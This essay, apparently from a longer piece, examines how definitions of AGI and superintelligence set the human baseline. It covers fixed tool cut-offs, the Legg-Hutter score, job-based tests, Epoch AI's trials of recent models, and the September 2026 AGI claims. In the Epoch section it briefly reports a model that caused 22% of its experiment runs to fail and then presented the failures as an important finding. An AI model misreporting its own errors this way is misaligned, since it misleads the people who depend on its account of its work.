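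The Metaculus exam tests whether a machine can do better than highly trained people who have everything except that machine. This is a good way to find out whether a new system adds something people couldn't already get elsewhere, but a poor way to date the arrival of AGI, because the result depends on how good the other systems those people can use are.

Results from one kind of test often don't carry over to another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a model's benchmark score doesn't by itself support conclusions about a product that combines the model with tools, or about the work people produce with that product. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. Companies that sold AI systems for legal research advertised them as free of hallucinations because the systems looked up their sources. Researchers who tested these systems found hallucinations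 in more than 17% of answers. A score without search would not have predicted that figure, and the companies' reasoning about search didn't predict it either.

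## Google DeepMind's proposal to fix people's tools at the level of 2010

Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind have published three frameworks that define AGI by comparing machines with people. Shane Legg co-wrote all three, but they differ on which tools people may use. One doesn't specify the tools, another allows people the same tools as the machine, and the most recent limits people to the technology of 2010, but only in its definition of superintelligence.

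### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by the share of people they outperform. It ranks narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Websites that pay people to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
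| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess engine | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

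A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers better than anyone can without one, so it meets the standard for Level 5 at that task. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't count it as AI. But their first principle is that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, which makes it hard to see why a calculator should be five levels below a chess engine. This looks like the AI effect, since arithmetic had stopped counting as intelligence long before 2023. The label makes little practical difference, because a calculator is too narrow to be AGI at any level.

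People's tools make more difference. Stockfish outperforms everyone at chess only if they play without it. Morris and colleagues also estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator, belongs at Level 3 because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but many people who need a picture would use a camera or image-editing software.

In their section on testing, Morris and colleagues call it an open question whether the people AI is compared with should have tools, possibly including AI tools. They think the answer may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. Using h(t), the current aided level, is sensible here because someone is choosing between two ways of getting people around, but it is less clear what the realistic alternative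 to AGI is.

### The same tools for both sides

A 2026 follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), proposes a firmer rule. It would test machines on ten broad abilities, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and place each score within the range of human scores. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks as the machines, with the same instructions and tools.

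Burnell and colleagues would test a machine together with its harness, the software that sets a model's memory, tools and number of attempts, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. But a model tested this way seems more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a machine can search the internet, questions about historical events no longer test its memory.

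Giving people and the machine the same tools avoids the objection that no machine can surpass people who can use it. People can use the machine's search engine and calculator but not the machine itself, so they can't copy its answers.

However, there is then no single human level. Suppose a machine answers 60% of a set of history questions from memory and 95% with a search engine, while people answer 40% and 90%. The machine leads by 20 points in one test and by 5 in the other, and both comparisons are fair. The same tool can also help one side more than the other. A tool that runs computer code is very useful to a language model but nearly useless to someone who can't program. And if the harness lets the machine consult other AI systems, people are allowed to consult them too, so the human level again rises as AI improves.

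### The group of 2010

Genewein and colleagues stop the human threshold from moving by fixing people's tools at the level of 2010. In their proposal, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem or task, with the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010.

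In the notation used earlier, the group's score is a fixed-date level, h(2010). The date blocks the argument as follows.

1. The group has only the tools that existed in 2010.
2. The machine appeared in some later year t, so it is not one of those tools.
3. Nobody in the group can give the machine the task and pass on its answer.
4. It therefore no longer follows that people score at least m(t).
5. When a better machine raises m(t), h(2010) stays where it was, so a machine can overtake it.

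The group could still get around this by spending its ten years building an equally good machine and using it. The limits on the group's size and time are meant to prevent this, and Genewein and colleagues judge that the group could not build an ASI first. That seems right, but the group might well build narrower machines. AlphaGo, which Genewein and colleagues mention as superhuman in a single domain, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A large group that started in 2010 and worked only on Go might have built something similar by 2020. The fixed level for Go could therefore be far above how well anyone could play in 2010.

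The 2010 limit on tools does not apply to AGI. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the performance of the median individual among "today's humans", but do not specify what tools that person has. If "today" means whenever the comparison takes place, the threshold still changes as people's tools change. If it means 2026, the median person may have a chatbot, and a machine would then have to match a person with a chatbot to count as AGI. If the person has no tools, the threshold is low for arithmetic and anything else people normally do on paper or a computer.

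It is also unclear which person a machine must match. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with "Competent AGI" in the earlier framework, but that level requires a machine to match the median *skilled* adult. Most people can't read Finnish, so a machine could match the median person at translating Finnish without translating anything, but it would have to translate well to match the median person who reads Finnish.

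### One task with three cut-off years

Any cut-off before the machine existed would prevent people from using it, so the choice of 2010 needs another justification. One way to examine that choice is to consider the same task with different cut-off years.

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it affects what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at Level 5, above the world's top scientists. Suppose the group of experts has ten years for the same task.

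| Cut-off | What the group starts with | Does AlphaFold outperform it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Microscopes, chemical analysis and newly discovered X-rays | Yes |
| 2010 | Computers, and experiments that reveal a protein's shape | For one protein, often not; for all known proteins, probably |
| 2026 | AlphaFold | No |

The experts of 1900 would have had to invent most of the field. Scientists first used X-rays to study crystals in 1912 and first determined the structure of a protein in 1958. With a 1900 cut-off, almost any useful prediction would beat the group. An ordinary laptop would also outperform the group at many tasks, so calling a machine superintelligent for beating it would mean little.

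By 2010 biologists could determine a protein's shape by experiment, although it might take months or years. Given ten years, tens of thousands of experts would often find the shape of a single protein, and their measurement would be at least as reliable as AlphaFold's prediction. But they couldn't cover all known proteins in that time. At one protein per person per year, 30,000 experts would finish 300,000, whereas DeepMind's public database has more than 200 million predictions. So whether the experts match AlphaFold depends on what counts as a single task, and choosing a cut-off year for tools doesn't determine that.

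The experts might also build AlphaFold. At the end of 2020, ten years after the cut-off, DeepMind presented the version that made AlphaFold famous. DeepMind is much smaller than the hypothetical group, but it used computer chips that a much larger industry had spent a decade improving, so it is uncertain whether the group could have built AlphaFold alone.

If the cut-off were 2026, people would have AlphaFold and could at least match it. A machine from 2030 could still outperform them, because it would not be one of their tools. But the group would have ten years to work with the AI systems of 2026, and Genewein and colleagues write that many of the largest AI organisations already aim to reach human-level AGI in the next decade. They can't rule out that progress will continue to accelerate after that. Tens of thousands of coordinated experts might therefore build an ASI within their ten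 years and give it the task, which the definition has to prevent.

The year 2010 is a reasonable choice because people already had the web, search engines and modern scientific software, but the rapid progress in neural networks that led to today's AI had not yet begun. Moving the date by a year or two would change little. Some tasks hardly depend on the year. For example, people in 1900 could already multiply ten-digit numbers correctly with a mechanical calculator.

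### What the machine learned after 2010

Fixing "cultural artifacts" is stricter than the fixed-date level defined earlier because it limits people's knowledge as well as their tools. The group has the textbooks of 2010, but a machine from 2026 has learned from text written up to that year. If the machine answers a question about a disease using research from 2018, part of its advantage over the group comes from other people's work.

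A thought experiment by Genewein and colleagues suggests a fairer comparison, though they use it for another purpose. They imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but only about the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that current models mostly recombine concepts people have already discovered.

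Applying the 2010 cut-off to the machine's training text as well would test how much it can discover for itself. But it would not be a good test of the machines people use, because nobody would want a medical AI trained on nothing written after 2010.

Nobody can assemble the group of 2010 either, so its score has to be an estimate. Open problems provide some evidence. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that an AI research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof, which Genewein and colleagues cite, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a claim about the limits of quantum computers that had been open since about 2009. Mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to prove it throughout the 2010s, even as their tools steadily improved. But only a few specialists had worked on it, so their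 failure is weak evidence about what tens of thousands of coordinated experts would have done. More generally, Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design a practical test of general intelligence above the human level.

### When adding people changes nothing

The "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues set aside, needs no cut-off year, because it depends only on whether a machine does as well alone as with people's help.

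Google DeepMind's researchers thought that requiring a machine to make people obsolete might be too demanding, because a machine could far outperform the group of 2010 and still benefit from people's help. Suppose the group would score 60 on some task, a machine would score 95 alone, and the machine with people's help would score 97. People would still add two points, so the machine wouldn't make them obsolete.

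If a group of people uses a machine well, and the machine scores the same with or without them, it must be at least as good as the group would be with only the tools of 2010. The group could have ignored the machine and worked as people did in 2010. If that had produced a better answer, the group would have used it, and the combined score would have been higher than the machine's. This assumes that people can recognise the better answer and still have the skills they had in 2010, and the evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt both.

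They also worried about people's part in getting worthwhile results. If a town asks a machine to design a park, the residents can improve the design by explaining what they want. A more capable machine might guess their wishes better, but asking them would still help. A machine could therefore fail this test because people know things about themselves that it doesn't, which isn't much of a limit on its intelligence.

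### A measure that doesn't mention people

Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on the Legg-Hutter score, a scale with no built-in human level. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons, acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards, which are numbers that indicate how well it is doing.

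One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the agent guesses how many heads there will be. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, guessing one head earns an average of 0.5 per round, and guessing none earns 0.25. Over many rounds, an intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

The score combines an agent's results in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

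Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent and **Υ(π)** is its score.
- **μ** is an environment, and the sum includes all computable environments.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is the chance of writing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

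A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A team of AIXI and people couldn't score higher, so people would be obsolete at the top of this scale, at least on average across all environments. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes explicit that which agent scores highest depends on the weights given to the environments.

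The Legg-Hutter score doesn't depend on a human standard that could change. But deciding whether a machine is at the human level still requires scoring people, and a person with a calculator is a different agent from the same person without one, so the question of which tools to count remains.

### Objections to the score

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only get closer to the true value, which makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Genewein and colleagues accept this and say they don't use the score literally.

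The score also depends on the programming language, or more precisely the reference computer, used to define K(μ). Because an interpreter lets a program in one language run in another, changing the language changes K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference doesn't matter for some purposes, but if it is 100 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

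In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference computer. They pick any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the same button. They then choose a reference computer that gives a huge weight to an environment that permanently stops rewarding any agent that departs from the policy. Always pressing the button is now close to the best possible strategy. With a suitable reference computer, any computable agent can score near the top of the scale, and a version of AIXI designed for a different reference computer can score near the bottom. Hutter helped to invent the score, but he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

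Leike and Hutter also report that attempts to find a natural reference computer have failed. So although nobody would choose such a contrived one in practice, people who disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent may have no neutral way to settle it.

Even with a sensible reference computer, Legg and Hutter's measure emphasizes simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 bits or fewer, which presumably don't include running a hospital. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, though it welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions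 in many environments. Occam's razor may help someone guess which environment they are in, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is more important.

Whether machines have already passed people can depend on how tasks are weighted. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that a single AI system combining the abilities of existing ones would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems. People can't solve most of those problems, and nobody has any reason to care about many of them. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the score to tasks of current and future human interest, or giving these tasks more weight. That would make the score more relevant, but human interests change with technology, so the standard could start changing again.

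### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* turns this dependence on weights into a general argument. It defines AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the agent, T is a set of tasks, μ is the probability of drawing each task (not an environment), Π is the way of scoring, and B is a budget that limits computation, memory, practice, time and the use of tools. To qualify, an agent must succeed on a large enough share of tasks drawn according to μ and meet further conditions, such as learning quickly and knowing how likely it is to be right.

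To prove that generality depends on μ, take an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. It can qualify as AGI if every draw produces the first task, but not if every draw produces the second. The agent is the same in both cases, so "this agent is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the probabilities. Only an agent that does well on every task can qualify under every choice of probabilities.

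*The Relativity of AGI* goes further and claims that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can stop an agent from qualifying, but its theorem proves less than that. If an agent may fail on up to 5% of draws, the theorem covers only changes that move more than 5% of the probability onto a task the agent fails, which obviously disqualifies it. But if the agent currently fails on 1% of draws, moving another 3% of the probability to such tasks raises its failures to at most 4%, and it still qualifies. A tiny change can disqualify only an agent that is already close to the limit.

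The definition also requires an agent to do better with external tools than without them, by at least some fixed amount. This odd rule is meant to ensure that the agent can use tools well, but an agent that already gets nearly full marks without tools has no room to improve, so it would not count as AGI. If multiplication were the only task, a person who could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would fail for the same reason.

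The main argument holds despite these problems, but it doesn't make AGI meaningless. An exam result also depends on the questions and on whether calculators are allowed, but people who know both can still compare results. The Legg-Hutter score uses one set of weights, and an employer who cares about particular jobs would choose others.

Limiting people to the technology of 2010 fixes their tools, but such a definition also needs a list of tasks and a weight for each one. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform the group on "virtually all tasks", which leaves both open. With the group's tools unchanged, a machine that wins on 80 tasks out of 100 has a success rate of 80% if every task counts equally, but 50% if the 20 tasks it loses make up half of what people care about.

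## Human level defined by paid work

One way to judge how much a task matters is by what employers pay for it. Several well-known definitions of AGI do this by comparing machines with people at work.

### The employment test

In his 2005 paper "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do that AI programs could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of jobs, which includes paralegals, proofreaders and geographers but also dishwashers and roofers' helpers. The sample came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Because it includes manual work, the test is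 broader than most definitions of AGI, which cover only cognitive tasks.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered that people do all of those jobs. But no single person does them all, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, conceded in *What is AGI?* (2013). MIRI still leaned towards the employment test. It thought an unusually skilled person might qualify for nearly every job after a lifetime of training, and that an AGI could train much faster.

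Nilsson wanted engineers to pass by building one system that could learn any of the jobs, not by writing 1,500 separate programs. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues adopted this as a "pragmatic" goal because they thought human intelligence was too varied to measure in detail.

Later definitions differ in how much work they cover and how well the machine has to do it.

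| Definition | Which work | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson (2005) | The jobs people ordinarily do | Perform them acceptably |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Most economically valuable work" | Outperform people |
| Surveys of AI experts (2016, 2022) | Every task | Work better and more cheaply than people |

*What will remain for people to do*, an essay on the future of paid work, defines AGI much as the surveys do, as machines that do all economically useful tasks more productively than people.

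The surveys add two instructions, which AI Impacts reproduces. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone has adopted them. Without these instructions, a machine might never qualify because a few customers prefer human waiters.

### Workers have tools

None of these definitions specifies what tools people have, but people use tools at work. An accountant, for example, could not keep clients for long without spreadsheets. A definition based on jobs therefore uses h(t), the current aided level, unless it specifies otherwise. The surveys compare "unaided machines" with workers who have whatever tools their employers provide, so the comparison is uneven.

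A chapter in OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* defends using the aided level. It argues that tests of writing or drawing should allow AI, as many mathematics exams allow calculators, because testing people without it would measure an unrealistic situation. Nilsson wanted machines to have tools as well, and in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) he recommended building "habile" systems that could learn to use software tools as people do.

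If the workers' tools include the machine itself, workers who use it well will always do at least as well as it does. This is a problem for OpenAI's definition, which requires the machine to outperform people, but not for Nilsson's, which only requires it to do the job acceptably. However, employers may expect more from everyone once better tools are available.

Comparing costs partly avoids the problem. Suppose a translator earns $50 an hour and uses a machine that costs $5 an hour, but never improves on the machine's translations. The machine alone does the same work for $5 an hour instead of $55, so an employer would have good reason to stop hiring translators. But the machine would still fail the surveys' definition, which requires it to be better as well as cheaper, because its translations are no better than those of a translator using it.

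### The list of jobs changes

When a machine takes over a task, the price of that task usually falls, and people look for other work. The work people are paid to do then changes, even if the machine's abilities stay the same.

Suppose a town has 100 workers, all on the same wage. Sixty calculate by hand, 25 are engineers and 15 are nurses. Someone invents a machine that can only calculate. The town decides to call a machine AGI if it can do most of the town's paid work, measured by total wages.

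The machine can do 60% of the work before anyone buys it, so it passes. The town then buys it, and running it costs as much as one worker's wage. Of the 60 human computers, 40 become programmers, 15 become engineers and five become nurses.

| Work | Spending before | Spending after | Can the machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 60 | 1 | Yes |
| Engineering | 25 | 40 | No |
| Nursing | 15 | 20 | No |
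| Programming | 0 | 40 | No |
| **Machine's share** | **60%** | **1%** | |

The machine now does 1/101 of the paid work, so it doesn't meet the definition of human level, even though it calculates as well as before and the town may be doing far more calculation than it used to.

This machine would clearly not be AGI, and no real economy has ever spent close to 60% of its wages on calculation. But even if a machine did 60% of the work across hundreds of occupations, its share could fall as soon as employers began to use it, provided people found new work.

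### How much work is new

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most Americans now work in job specialties that didn't exist in 1940. A 2022 version of the study put the share at 60% of employment in 2018, and VoxEU's *The Geography and Determinants of ‘New Work’ in the United States* (2024) puts it at 63%.

The estimate relies on an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the jobs people write on their census forms. The index has about 30,000 occupational titles, and staff add new ones as they notice them. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions to find when each title first appeared. "Technician, fingernail" arrived in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. New work can take years to enter the index. The Wright brothers each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but the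 index had no entry for airplane designers until 1950.

A new job title doesn't always mean a new kind of work. Autor and colleagues note that new work often applies new expertise to an old activity, or turns a small trade into a larger one. A machine that could do everything an electrician did in 1940 could perhaps learn to install solar panels fairly quickly. So the 60% figure probably overstates how much the abilities that employers pay for have changed.

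The study also complicates the story of the town, where every human computer found another job. Autor and colleagues matched patents with occupations. Inventions that improved what an occupation produces, as better solar cells do for electricians, led to new job titles and more employment. When an invention did the workers' own tasks, like a machine for processing mail, employment fell and no new titles followed. New work appeared, but it wasn't concentrated in the occupations that machines were taking over.

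People may also stop finding new work. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, and no new jobs for horses appeared. *Will we ever run out of new jobs* quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that people differ from horses because they have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. People have had that advantage over past machines, but a machine that learned new jobs as quickly as people do would remove it. An essay in Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* predicts that machines will also be able to do many of the new jobs. In that case, the list of paid jobs could keep changing without making it harder for a machine to qualify as human-level.

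### Fixing the list of tasks

Forecasters can keep the list from changing by using the tasks of a single year. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, uses the tasks of 2020, so work that people start doing later doesn't count. The weights have to stay fixed too, so that a machine that can do 60% of the 2020 tasks doesn't drop to 1% when those tasks become cheap. In the example, the town would keep using its original spending, and the machine would still pass with 60%.

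Nilsson saw part of the problem in 2005. He expected many jobs to disappear, as buggy-whip making had, so he changed his test to ask whether machines could automate a job, whether or not they had done so. A job can then stay on the list after people stop doing it. MIRI went further and suggested a standard list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. Exams would be easier to run than a trial of every job, though passing one does not guarantee doing the job well.

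A fixed list of jobs slowly goes out of date. If new specialties replaced old ones at a steady rate between 1940 and 2018, and made up 60% of employment by the end, about 11% of employment moved into new specialties each decade. At that rate, a list from 2020 would still cover nearly nine-tenths of jobs in 2030, which is good enough for most forecasts. It would be much less useful in 2100, and AI may speed up the change. In the calculating machine example, the machine passes a test based on the town's old list even though it can't do any of the jobs people there still have.

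Even if the list of tasks stays the same, the tools people use for them can change. Accountants prepared tax returns in 2020 and still do, but in 2026 they can use AI. To keep the human level constant, a forecaster would also have to limit accountants to the tools of 2020, as Google DeepMind's researchers limit their group of experts to the technology of 2010.

### AGI as an economic term

The physicist Matt von Hippel thinks that AGI makes sense as a product but not as a scientific concept. He argued this in October 2025 in the 4 gravitons post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, in response to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released when things burned. She thinks the term "general intelligence" doesn't refer to anything real, and that researchers should study particular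 abilities instead.

Von Hippel largely agrees about the science. Computers differ in memory, speed, the algorithms they run and how well they learn, and there is no reason to expect that one quantity underlies all of these. Ordinary computers can already run any algorithm. He thinks AGI researchers want computers to use the fast but unreliable shortcuts that people use when they have no algorithm, but no shortcut works for every problem.

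But von Hippel points out that a word processor isn't a scientific category either. Handling words involves many abilities. Typewriters provided some of them long before computers, and people, including von Hippel, are still paid for others, such as writing. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it transformed secretarial work without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. In the same way, AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks, well enough, that people use it instead of hiring someone.

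This explains how people can use the term sensibly without a theory of general intelligence. Another chapter of the OECD volume gives some support to his point about secretaries. New technology often changes a whole process instead of doing each step as people did, so comparing a machine with people task by task may poorly predict whom it will replace.

The strongest objection to von Hippel's definition is that it depends on the labour market as well as on the machine. Word processors took over tasks that stayed much the same afterwards, but the tasks that employers hire people for keep changing. Von Hippel's standard is that human intelligence "stops being economically viable", so it has to cover work that nobody has thought of yet.

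Because of what economists call comparative advantage, even a machine that was better than people at everything might not meet this standard. Suppose that in an hour a firm's machine can draft 10 contracts or answer 20 letters, while a person can draft one contract or answer 10 letters. If the machine answers 10 letters, the firm loses the five contracts it could have drafted in that half hour. If the person answers them, the firm loses only one contract. As long as machine time is scarce, the firm does better by paying the person to answer letters.

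If the firm could buy more machine time cheaply, it would have no reason to pay the person much. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage. The Foresight Institute quotes the economist Robin Hanson on the possibility that machines will do almost all jobs for less than that. So whether the same machine counts as AGI could depend on the price of computer chips.

Economic value can also be too easy a standard. AI Impacts notes that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and that by this measure a microscope might be "super-human". Von Hippel can answer that a microscope does only one kind of task, but then the definition needs a list of tasks, and he has to choose between today's list and one that changes over time.

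*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* raises a different objection, that OpenAI's definition reduces social and scientific questions to economic ones. That is a good reason not to make AGI the main goal of AI research, but it matters less to someone who only wants to forecast what will happen to jobs.

### How AI does on real work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

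Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain the scoring in their report on an earlier round, published in October. A model's score is the share of items on a grading checklist that its work satisfied, and only 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. In that round Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Both models would have scored zero on Nilsson's measure, which is the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably.

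The models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to design feasible experiments, and some of their mistakes were serious. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, produced a graph cluttered with too much information. Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment.

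Epoch's list of tasks has already changed the way the town's did. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The published results cover five categories of work. If the chart task had counted as a sixth category and Fable 5.1 had received full marks on it, the model's average would have been 71% instead of 65%. Removing the task makes sense for Epoch, which wants to know what its staff still have to do, but if testers always remove the tasks that AI can do, no model will ever pass.

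Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the models on a wider range of work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, which they called smart but expensive.

Testers can disagree about whether a model can do even a single job. Writers at the newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, tried it on every practical task they could think of, and described it as one of the first models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". But Kan and colleagues found its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, bad at software engineering. The newsletter's writers described their experience of using the model, while Kan and colleagues graded set tasks, so the two groups may have had different standards for what an engineer should be able to do.

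AI companies also publish results on office work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This is clear progress, but comparing the model with an office worker would also require the worker's score, time and pay.

None of these results shows how close AI is to doing "most economically valuable work". Epoch's tasks come from one small employer. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best AI models to matter most, and left out government and real estate. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other tests do. Their approach is reasonable for tracking the best models, but a test of OpenAI's definition would need to cover the whole economy, including work that there is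 no urgency to automate.

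## The announcements of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Within a week Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived."

Brockman's other remarks were more cautious. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When the question came up of whether this was an official declaration, Brockman replied that AGI used to matter contractually, because of an earlier agreement with Microsoft, but no longer did. He now called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company wasn't officially calling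 the model AGI, though Brockman said he personally thought "we're there".

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with that definition. The obvious evidence would be a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from paid occupations, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

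### Looking for a test

The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on AGI, tried to check the claims a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. So the society listed the tests that researchers have proposed and looked for Astra's results on each.

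The list includes Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Atari games, robots and self-driving cars. It also includes the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain from the machine's design. Astra had no results for many of these. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test.

The results OpenAI had published varied widely. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, was 57.2%, labelled "with tools".

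The society also warned against giving Astra credit for other systems' work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. Someone who says "AI" has reached human level may be combining the abilities of several systems, much as a definition based on jobs combines the abilities of many people.

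### How ARC-AGI-3 sets the human level

The most detailed comparison of Astra with people comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are meant to measure that efficiency.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then win several increasingly difficult levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that prior knowledge would help as little as possible.

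The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Roughly ten people played each game, and each had one attempt at a game they had never seen. A game went into the set only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that number is h and the machine takes a actions, the machine's score for the level is

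(h/a)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, a machine that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* adds that a machine gets only a little extra credit for beating the baseline, and that later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine loses no points for reasoning at length between moves or using any tools it has.

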